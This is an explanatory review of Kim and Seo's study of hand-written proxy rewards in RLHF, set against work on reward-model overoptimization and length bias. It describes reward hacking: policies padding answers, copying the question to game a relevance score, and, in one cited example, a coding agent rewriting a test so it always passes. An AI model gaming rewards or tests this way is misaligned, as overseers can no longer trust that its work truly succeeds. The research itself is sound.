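# Imitating a reward model with length and relevance: Kim and Seo's study of proxy rewards

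## Proxy rewards and the length problem in RLHF

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained language models on short, hand-written reward formulas to see whether a strong learned reward model's score also rose. A formula that rewarded length alone failed this test because the learned model's score climbed for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. A formula that rewarded length in proportion to relevance, and only on questions that allow many different answers, passed.

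### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from preference judgments. It is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT.

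The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Reinforcement learning later starts from the resulting SFT model.

Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every two responses in a ranking form a preference pair, so a ranking of four yields six pairs. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of preference judgments, in which someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more current, more cautious and many times longer, but this pair alone doesn't show which of those properties led to the choice.

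The reward model has to generalize from thousands of pairs like this one. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the output layer and adding one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ to the difference between their scores:

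$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Raters should prefer a response that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

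The last stage is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model being trained, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage, and the responses it scores may become less and less like the ones they judged.

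For that reason the objective contains a second term, a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the SFT model's. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

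The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, a known result that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in their analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the SFT model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The scale of a hand-written reward therefore matters, as well as the order in which it ranks responses.

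Kim and Seo kept this objective and replaced r with their formulas.

### Proxy reward, gold reward model and human preference

Whatever is used as r is a proxy reward, the score that training maximizes as a stand-in for what people want. Human preference is less definite. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the researchers describe their method as fitting the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those labelers and themselves, rather than "human values" at large. Measuring human preference is also expensive, and researchers would need new judgments at every checkpoint to follow it through a training run.

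Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

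The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be fitted constants:

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline began later. In this setup, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

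Later researchers took up the design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, uses a large gold model to simulate human labels through repeated rounds of reward-model training. The design's main limitation, which Gao and colleagues state, is that it captures the gap between proxy and gold but leaves out the gap between the gold labels and what people intend.

Kim and Seo borrowed the idea of a gold model but used it to evaluate policies instead of labeling training data. Their gold model is StarlingRM-34B, an open model trained on AI feedback, so it reflects the judgments of human raters only indirectly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, every proxy learned from gold labels, which built in some agreement between the two scores. Kim and Seo's formulas count words and compare texts without using gold labels, so if the gold score rises while the policy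 maximizes such a formula, the agreement is an empirical result rather than a product of training. The gold model still influenced the design, because Kim and Seo added features to the formula step by step with the aim of making the scores agree.

### Overoptimization, reward hacking and length bias

Overoptimization means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Kim and Seo's length-only run meets both definitions, since the policy's answers kept gaining length reward for thousands of steps after their gold score began to drop.

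In reward hacking, a policy raises its reward through a shortcut that does not serve the reward's purpose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to pass a software test and rewrites the test so that it always passes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this can hold for two reward functions only if one of them is constant. So no useful formula comes with a general guarantee against reward hacking, and an experiment like Kim and Seo's can show only that two scores rose together in the training runs the researchers carried out.

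Length bias is the tendency of a judge or reward model to score longer responses higher regardless of their content. Longer answers are often better, so a preference for them is not always bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), language models acting as judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, but a longer summary may cover more of the article. *Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a cleaner test on five models by padding answers with filler. Llama 3.3-70B clearly favored the padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five correctly chose it most of the time. Results also vary with the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench, but cautions against generalizing from its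 single rubric.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which a reward model could come to overvalue length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model may extend that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. Alternatively, length and quality may share a cause, such as informativeness, in which case selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. In their own experiments, they found it a problem that optimized policies gave very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

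### The 2023 claim that length explains most of the gain

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of RLHF's success came from longer outputs and gave an answer that Kim and Seo later set out to test. They ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three preference datasets: WebGPT, which holds human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack, which holds technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes; and RLCD, which holds synthetic preferences over conversations. PPO made the outputs longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230.

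To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Improvement within a bucket cannot come from a shift to longer outputs, so the average improvement across buckets, divided by the total reward gain, gives the share of the gain that length does not explain. That share was 2% on WebGPT.

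The WebGPT figure needs some care because outputs before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, so few buckets allowed a fair comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the outputs shorter, and the share rose to only 15%. Stack's share was much higher, at 53%, probably in part because its SFT outputs were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

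They then discarded the learned reward model and ran PPO on length alone, with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls in a straight line on both sides, reaching 0 for an empty response and again at twice the target. To compare the resulting models with the SFT model they used AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, in which a set of language-model "annotators" chooses between two outputs, on 500 held-out prompts for each dataset.

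| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against SFT: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT: length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate against SFT: longest of eight SFT outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward nearly equaled the learned one on WebGPT and slightly beat it on the other two datasets. Singhal and colleagues concede that their metric, which uses simulated annotators, may itself be biased toward long text. The bottom row of the table suggests that this bias isn't the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight SFT outputs on WebGPT gave longer text than length-only PPO did (141 tokens against 118) but a lower win rate, so training for length had also changed something else.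 Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that this was due to the KL penalty. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the policy incurs a smaller penalty if it reaches the target by writing more descriptively. The drop on RLCD without the penalty, from 64% to 51%, fits this hypothesis, though on Stack the penalty made almost no difference.

They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favored longer responses only mildly. A rule that always picks the longer response would have matched the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet the learned reward correlated strongly with length among responses to the same prompt, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most training pairs, and the few they came to predict confidently were largely those where the longer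 response had won.

In 2023, researchers could conclude from this that current reward models captured only shallow aspects of human preference, and that a policy could get most of RLHF's measured benefit by writing longer responses. Kim and Seo's result contradicts the simple form of that conclusion for a length reward with no target and a training run more than ten times as long. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested. An older model rewarded verbosity, while several newer ones penalized it.

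## How the interpretable reward is built

Kim and Seo presented the same reward formula in two versions of their paper, with a different argument for it in each. In the first, *Preference-free Alignment Learning with Regularized Relevance Reward* (February 2024), they start from relevance and add length. In the published version, they start from length, add relevance, and call the result the Reverse Engineered Reward (RER).

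### The February 2024 argument from relevance

The February version argued that reward models trained on preferences can rate a long answer highly even when it is off topic. Its evidence was SynRel, a test of 530 questions, each with a short relevant answer and a long irrelevant one. Four preference-trained reward models scored the relevant answer higher only 45% to 60% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Contriever, a retrieval model built to match questions with passages, was right every time. StarlingRM-34B, the published version's gold model, was not among the four, so these results don't show that it has the same weakness.

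SynRel varies length and relevance together, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The four models were not simply preferring longer answers, since that would score 0%, but a model could score 100% by always picking the shorter answer, regardless of the question. Some of Contriever's perfect score may reflect such a preference. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that Contriever and similar models favor short texts, scoring a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. Unlike SynRel's, the response pairs that Kim, Oh and Lee generate in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* separate content from length.

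Many newer reward models are good at spotting off-topic answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test named Focus, in which a model has to pick the one on-topic answer out of four. Guessing would score 25%, and the top models on the benchmark scored between 80% and 98%. Malik and colleagues produced the off-topic answers by altering each question slightly and having a language model answer the altered question. The design doesn't take length into account, so a model with a high Focus score could still prefer a long irrelevant answer to a short relevant one.

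The February version used Contriever's score alone as the reward, and the policy hacked it, even though Contriever recognizes relevance well. About 40% of the responses copied the question, the average length fell from 173 to 69 tokens, and the trained model won only 20% of comparisons with the SFT model, where 50% would mean no change.

The way Contriever computes relevance makes copying an attractive shortcut. It turns each text into a vector M, and the relevance of a response ŷ to a question x is the inner product of the two vectors. A response that repeats the question word for word scores

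$$M(x) \cdot M(x) = \lVert M(x) \rVert^2$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a response can score higher than a copy of the question only if its vector is longer than the question's. A real answer has to contain words not in the question, which usually change the direction of its vector.

The other findings of Fayyaz and colleagues fit this behavior. Retrievers gave higher scores to passages that used a name in exactly the same form as the question, and to passages that repeated the name. Contriever averages over all the words of a text, so extra material dilutes the part that matches. In the hardest test, each pair had one passage that repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer, and one that contained the answer among unrelated sentences. The version of Contriever that Kim and Seo used preferred the passage with the answer in only one of 250 pairs (0.4%). The passages came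 from an encyclopedia rather than a chatbot, but these results suggest that a high Contriever score means a text is about the same thing as the question, not that it answers the question.

The February version "regularized" relevance with a reward for length and a penalty for repetition, so a two-line copy of the question could no longer get a high reward.

### Length, repetition and query relevance

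The published version begins with the length incentive (LI), which is the number of words in the response divided by 100:

$$\mathrm{LI}(\hat y) = \frac{\text{words in } \hat y}{100}$$

A 250-word response scores 2.5. Unlike the length reward of Singhal and colleagues, LI has no target length and keeps rising as the response gets longer. It also does not depend on the question.

The easiest way to produce more words is to repeat earlier ones. When asked why turkey became the official food of Thanksgiving, a model trained on LI wrote a few paragraphs and then repeated a whole paragraph word for word. Kim and Seo therefore multiplied LI by a repetition penalty (RP), the share of the response's three-word sequences that are unique:

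$$\mathrm{RP}(\hat y) = \frac{\text{unique three-word sequences in } \hat y}{\text{all three-word sequences in } \hat y}$$

Despite the name, a higher RP is better. It equals 1 when no three-word sequence occurs twice, and it approaches 0 when a response keeps repeating the same phrase.

The product of LI and RP has a simple meaning. A response of n words contains n − 2 three-word sequences, and if u of them are distinct, then

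$$\mathrm{LI} \cdot \mathrm{RP} = \frac{n}{100} \cdot \frac{u}{n-2} \approx \frac{u}{100}$$

For any response of reasonable length, the product is close to the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by 100. Repeating a paragraph word for word adds almost no distinct sequences, so it barely raises the product. Restating a point in different words or changing the subject does add them.

Changing the subject is the shortcut that query relevance (QR) is meant to block. QR is the Contriever score from the February version, now used as a multiplier:

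$$\mathrm{QR}(x, \hat y) = M(x) \cdot M(\hat y)$$

This is the first term that depends on the question. With LI and RP alone, a varied 300-word essay on volcanoes would earn the same reward whether the user asked about volcanoes or tax returns.

The results depended heavily on the similarity measure, so multiplying length by any plausible measure of relevance is not enough. Further tests in the February version used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The full formula reached a win rate of 37.2% with the inner product. With cosine similarity, which removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, the win rate was 17.1%, below the SFT model's 23.2%. A version of Contriever with additional supervised training reached 38.3%, while SimCSE, a model of general sentence similarity, reached only 26.1%.

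QR and LI also have opposite weaknesses. LI favors long text whatever its content, while Contriever's scores tend to fall as text gets longer. This may help explain why the product worked better than either term alone. In the published version, Kim and Seo found that relevance alone failed to raise the gold score, much as length alone had.

### A different reward for closed-ended questions

The product of LI, RP and QR still rewards length on every question, even those that need only a few words. When asked for three antonyms of a word, a model trained on this product listed well over three. Kim and Seo therefore divided questions into two types. Open-ended questions, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", allow many different answers. Closed-ended questions, such as how many films there are in the *Fast and Furious* series, call for a constrained and consistent answer.

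For closed-ended questions, the formula drops LI and QR and uses reference answer relevance (AR), the Contriever similarity between the response and a stored reference answer y:

$$\mathrm{AR}(y, \hat y) = M(y) \cdot M(\hat y)$$

The full formula is

$$\begin{aligned} \text{open-ended questions:} \quad & \mathrm{RER} = \mathrm{RP} \times \mathrm{LI} \times \mathrm{QR} \\ \text{closed-ended questions:} \quad & \mathrm{RER} = \mathrm{RP} \times F(\mathrm{AR}) \end{aligned}$$

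F rescales AR so that it covers the same range as LI, which Kim and Seo did to keep training stable. A linear map from one range to another has the form

$$F(a) = \mathrm{LI}_{\min} + \frac{a - \mathrm{AR}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AR}_{\max} - \mathrm{AR}_{\min}} \, \big(\mathrm{LI}_{\max} - \mathrm{LI}_{\min}\big)$$

Suppose AR runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and LI from 0 to 4. An AR of 1.25 is three quarters of the way up its range, so rescaling turns it into 3. Without rescaling, an excellent answer to a closed-ended question could receive a much lower reward than an ordinary long answer to an open-ended one, and the policy would learn mostly from the open-ended questions.

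GPT-4 labeled about 120,000 questions as open-ended or closed-ended. The prompt defined open-ended questions as those whose answers can be "relatively anything and creative". Kim and Seo checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with about 83%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is roughly seven points, so by their judgment between a tenth and a quarter of the questions may have received the wrong reward. Some labels look arbitrary. GPT-4 marked a question about deodorizing clothes without washing them as open-ended and a question about healing cuticles as closed-ended, although both ask for practical advice. The labels were still useful, since assigning the types at random lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.2% to 34.8%.

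Unlike a reward model, the closed-ended branch also needs a reference answer for every question. The training data already paired each prompt with an answer, so Kim and Seo did not have to collect any, but anyone applying the formula to prompts without answers would have to find or write them.

The procedure as a whole still uses human preferences, though the February title might suggest otherwise. One of the two main datasets was Anthropic-HH, in which people chose between pairs of assistant replies, and the SFT model for that dataset was trained on about 161,000 of the chosen replies. The published abstract more accurately claims only that the reward needs no dataset of pairwise human feedback.

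AR measures how closely a response resembles the reference, not whether it is correct. If the reference gives the number of films as ten, an otherwise identical response that gives eleven will probably score almost as well as one that gives ten. Fayyaz and colleagues report that Contriever does poorly at detecting whether a passage contains an answer, which is consistent with this, though they compared questions with passages rather than answers with answers.

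### How the responses changed at each step

Kim and Seo trained a separate policy on each formula, starting from the same SFT model, and measured each policy's responses to AlpacaEval's instructions. For relevance, they asked GPT-4 to judge every sentence, a check that doesn't depend on Contriever. The figures below are for Anthropic-HH.

| Reward | Average tokens | Four-word repetition | Relevant sentences |
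|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| LI | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| LI × RP | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| LI × RP × QR | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| RER | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |

RP nearly halved the repetition and restored about half of the relevance lost with the length reward. Adding QR restored about another third, but also made the responses slightly longer, from 285 to 305 tokens. The average length fell only with the separate reward for closed-ended questions. None of the formulas made the responses more relevant than those of the SFT model.

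### What "conditioned on relevance" means

On an open-ended question, 100 more words raise LI by 1, so if RP and QR stay the same, the reward rises by RP × QR. With an RP of 0.95 and a QR of 1.2, those words add 1.14. If both values are 0.5, they add 0.25. Extra length adds little to the reward when relevance is low, and it would add nothing if QR were zero.

The formula sets no minimum relevance that a response must reach before length counts, so a long enough response can make up for low relevance.

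The reward for a closed-ended question omits LI, so length does not directly increase it, however relevant the response is. Adding words changes the reward only if it changes RP or the response's resemblance to the reference, which could still favor a long response when the reference is long. GPT-4 assigned the question types in advance, so the policy cannot get a length reward on a closed-ended question by changing how it writes.

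An invented example shows how the terms interact. Three responses answer the same open-ended question. A is short and to the point, B is long, repetitive and mostly off topic, and C is long, varied and relevant.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 80 | 300 | 400 |
| RP | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| QR | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| LI | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| LI × RP | 0.76 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| LI + RP + QR | 2.95 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
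| LI × RP × QR | 0.91 | 0.75 | 3.6 |

A scores higher than B only when all three terms are multiplied together. B wins on length alone, and it still wins after the repetition penalty is applied. B also wins if the three terms are added, because each additional 100 words then adds a full point regardless of relevance, and B's 2.2-point lead in length outweighs the other two terms.

A's lead over B is narrow and depends on both multipliers. If B were just as irrelevant but less repetitive, with an RP of 0.9, its product would be 1.35 and it would beat A again. The formula reduces the reward for irrelevant length, but a long, irrelevant response can still win.

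C scores almost four times as much as A, although A is more relevant. If C doubled in length with the same RP and QR, its reward would also double, to 7.2. The formula sets no length at which a relevant answer stops earning more reward. In training, length was limited by the KL penalty and by the cap of 512 or 768 tokens that Kim and Seo set on responses.

### Multiplying or adding the terms

Kim and Seo multiplied the terms so that each would limit the others. To test this choice, they trained one model on the product and another on the sum, using the AlpacaFarm dataset. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval and on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks that mostly call for constrained answers and are scored by how much the output overlaps with a reference.

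| | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Average tokens | 165 | 199 |
| Four-word repetition | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| SuperNI score | 34.9 | 31.4 |

The difference in win rate is too small to mean much, since with 805 instructions each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. But the policy trained on the product wrote responses that were about 17% shorter and less repetitive, and it scored 3.5 points higher on SuperNI. The invented example shows that a sum can rank a long, irrelevant response above a short, relevant one, but the policy trained on the sum did not collapse into writing such responses. It achieved most of the preference gain over the SFT model's 23.2% without multiplication.

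## What matching the gold reward model means

Kim and Seo counted a formula as a success if the score from the gold model, StarlingRM-34B, rose with the formula's own score while PPO trained a policy to maximize the formula. They ran the test on two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one for Anthropic-HH and one for AlpacaFarm. They did a separate run for each formula, with up to 5,000 PPO steps on about 20,000 prompts. Every 500 steps, the policy answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and they averaged both scores over those answers.

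Kim and Seo summarized each run with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two scores order the checkpoints. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed. PPO pushes the formula's score up for most of a run, so the coefficient mainly indicates whether the gold score was rising as well. It doesn't measure how much the gold score rose, so a tiny gain at every checkpoint would also give 1.

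### The gold score under each formula

| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| LI | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| LI × RP | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| LI × RP × QR | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RER | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. This suggests that the gold model gave higher scores to longer answers up to a point, and that the length incentive kept making answers longer after that. With the repetition penalty, the gold score on Anthropic-HH still fell, but by much less.

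Multiplying in query relevance made the Anthropic-HH run succeed. On AlpacaFarm, Kim and Seo judged that relevance contributed little, although the coefficient rose from 0.63 to 0.86, the same as for Anthropic-HH. They evidently considered the shape of the curves as well as the coefficients. RER started more slowly than the other formulas but rose most steadily on both datasets.

The coefficients are easier to interpret with the formula behind them. If d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks, and no two checkpoints tie, then

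$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

With ten points, no ordering gives a value that rounds to 0.86 or 0.97. With eleven, all eight values in the table are possible, so Kim and Seo probably included the untrained SFT model along with ten checkpoints. With eleven points, 0.99 means the two scores gave the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbors.

Kim and Seo also ran RER for 10,000 steps on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, a stronger chat model. The two scores generally rose together again, but they leveled off after about 5,000 steps in the smaller model and 2,000 in the larger one, and often fluctuated after that. This is milder than the collapse under the length reward, but it doesn't rule out a collapse in the gold score under harder optimization. The runs used an adaptive KL penalty, which grows when the policy drifts too far from its starting point.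 Kim and Seo also plotted their scores against training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used the distance the policy had moved, which better measures how hard the reward has been optimized.

### What the separate reward for closed-ended questions added

To see what branching contributed, Kim and Seo trained one Anthropic-HH policy on RER and another on the unbranched formula, LI × RP × QR, then compared the final policies' gold scores by question type. The scores differed mainly on closed-ended questions, where the policy trained on the unbranched formula scored lower.

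Kim and Seo then had each policy answer every AlpacaEval instruction ten times and computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in each answer overlap with those in the other nine. A high value means the policy gives nearly the same answer every time. The policy trained on RER and a policy trained directly on the gold model both answered closed-ended questions more consistently than open-ended ones. Policies trained without branching varied their answers too much on both types.

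A high Self-BLEU shows that the responses are consistent, but ten copies of the same wrong answer would also score very high. The result is also close to what one would expect from the formula's design, because a single stored reference answer pulls all ten responses toward the same text. The gold-trained policy showed the same pattern without any labels for question type, which is more informative.

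### Why length was enough for Singhal and colleagues

Singhal and colleagues had found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the benefit of a learned reward. Their experiment differed from Kim and Seo's in three ways that explain much of the conflict between their results.

Their reward peaked at a target length, which removed the incentive to keep growing the answers that LI creates.

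Singhal and colleagues also trained only briefly, usually for 150 to 200 steps, and found no general improvement in runs of up to 400. Steps are not directly comparable between the two studies, because Singhal and colleagues processed 64 responses per step, while the settings in the February 2024 version of Kim and Seo's paper imply between 8 and 32. By these figures, a 200-step run used about 13,000 responses, and Kim and Seo's gold score peaked after somewhere between 8,000 and 48,000. Singhal and colleagues may therefore have stopped before or around the point where the gold score would have begun to fall.

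Finally, they measured success by simulated preference and never followed a gold score through training. This difference matters a great deal, because Kim and Seo's own length-only policy also did fairly well with language-model judges:

| Benchmark, judged by GPT-4 | SFT model | LI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-Bench, win rate against the SFT model | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against text-davinci-003 | 15.9% | 16.9% |
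| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, but a win rate of 67.5% is more than three standard errors above an even split. The one-point gain on AlpacaEval is within the noise, and the MT-Bench score fell. Kim and Seo chose each final policy by its proxy reward, which for LI favors the checkpoint with the longest answers, so the policy that won on Vicuna-Bench probably came from well after the gold score's peak. They attribute the win to the known bias of language-model judges toward verbose answers. If they are right, GPT-4 scored overlong answers more favorably than StarlingRM-34B did, and the finding that length alone fails depends partly on the choice of evaluator.

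In a more direct comparison in the February version, Kim and Seo trained Vicuna-7B with the target-length reward of Singhal and colleagues, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 73.7% to 65.7%. So a length reward can hurt performance even when it has a target and GPT-4 is the judge. Vicuna was a much stronger starting point than the models Singhal and colleagues used, so it may have had less to gain from writing more.

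### Matching scores, matching policies and matching rankings

"Matching" a gold reward model could mean that a formula's score and the model's rise together during training, that the two produce similar policies when used as rewards, or that they give the higher score to the same response in a pair. Kim and Seo's criterion is only that the scores rise together, which doesn't guarantee either of the others.

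The evidence on similar policies is mixed. In length, repetition and relevance, the responses of the RER policy resembled those of a policy trained on StarlingRM-34B itself (an average of 243 tokens against 220, for instance). How much of the gold model's benefit did the formula recover? Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a ratio that suits this question:

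$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is a policy's average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the proxy, and π* is the policy trained on the gold model with the same settings. A value of 1 means that training on the proxy raised the gold score as much as training on the gold model did. Kim and Seo report gold scores only as curves, but GPT-4's win rates can be used in place of J. By that measure, RER recovered 91% of the gold model's gain on Vicuna-Bench and 57% on AlpacaEval. The policy trained on the gold model also lost much more of its ability on other tasks than the policy trained on RER.

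RER matches the gold model poorly at ranking pairs of responses. Kim and Seo tested this on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. StarlingRM-34B was right on 85.1% of pairs and RER on 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Without branching, the formula was right on only 45.4%.

Response length probably explains some of that last figure. In RewardBench's mathematics section, people wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones, which were usually longer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A formula that multiplies by length will tend to choose the wrong answer in such pairs.

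### How a poor ranker can train a good policy

It may seem odd that a formula which is right on three pairs in five can raise the gold score almost without interruption for 5,000 steps. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective, which weights the SFT model's responses by exp(r/β), shows why this is possible. Write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means harder optimization, and let g be the gold score. Differentiating the average gold score of this policy gives

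$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, g)$$

for each prompt. The gold score rises as long as, among the responses the current policy writes to a prompt, those with higher proxy rewards tend to have higher gold scores as well. The tendency can be weak. It only has to stay positive as the policy changes, and how the formula would rank responses that the policy never writes makes no difference. PPO follows this ideal path only approximately, but the equation accounts for the main results. Among an SFT model's short answers, the longer ones tend to be better, so the covariance between length and gold score starts out positive. Once the answers are already long and repetitive, it turns negative and the gold score falls.

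RewardBench's responses come from many models, and its prompts include reasoning, coding and safety questions that are rare in AlpacaEval. Kim and Seo acknowledge that their results might have been entirely different on such prompts.

Experiments with learned reward models also show that ranking accuracy does not reliably predict training results. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with PPO's performance as measured by the gold score, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. For PPO, accuracy was more informative on pairs that compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues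 explain that PPO soon moves the policy's responses into the upper range of quality, where agreement between proxy and gold matters most.

Kim and colleagues studied 14 reward models for mathematics, where the correctness of an answer can replace a gold model. They measured overoptimization by having a policy write many answers to each problem and letting the reward model pick its favorite from larger and larger sets. With f(x) as the true-reward curve, g(x) as the proxy curve and x as the square root of the KL divergence, the degree of overoptimization is

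$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\, dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\, dx}$$

where k is the largest value of x in the experiment. It is 0 if the two curves coincide. Across the 14 models, accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in γ, while γ explained more than 70% of the variation in how well PPO worked. Some of γ's success is unsurprising, since it already measures how a policy does when it optimizes the reward model, though by a simpler method than PPO.

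Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on precise ranking. They offer this to explain why one way of scoring their benchmark predicted PPO's results less well than another, but they did not test it separately. The explanation fits RER, whose score changes gradually as a response gains relevant and varied text. However, they studied learned reward models on mathematics, and no one appears to have computed γ for a hand-written formula like RER.

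### Does the evidence support "only"?

Kim and Seo's data support the claim that rewarding length alone fails. They give weaker support to the claims that rewarding length works only in proportion to relevance and only on open-ended questions, although the result is often easiest to state as a rule with both limits.

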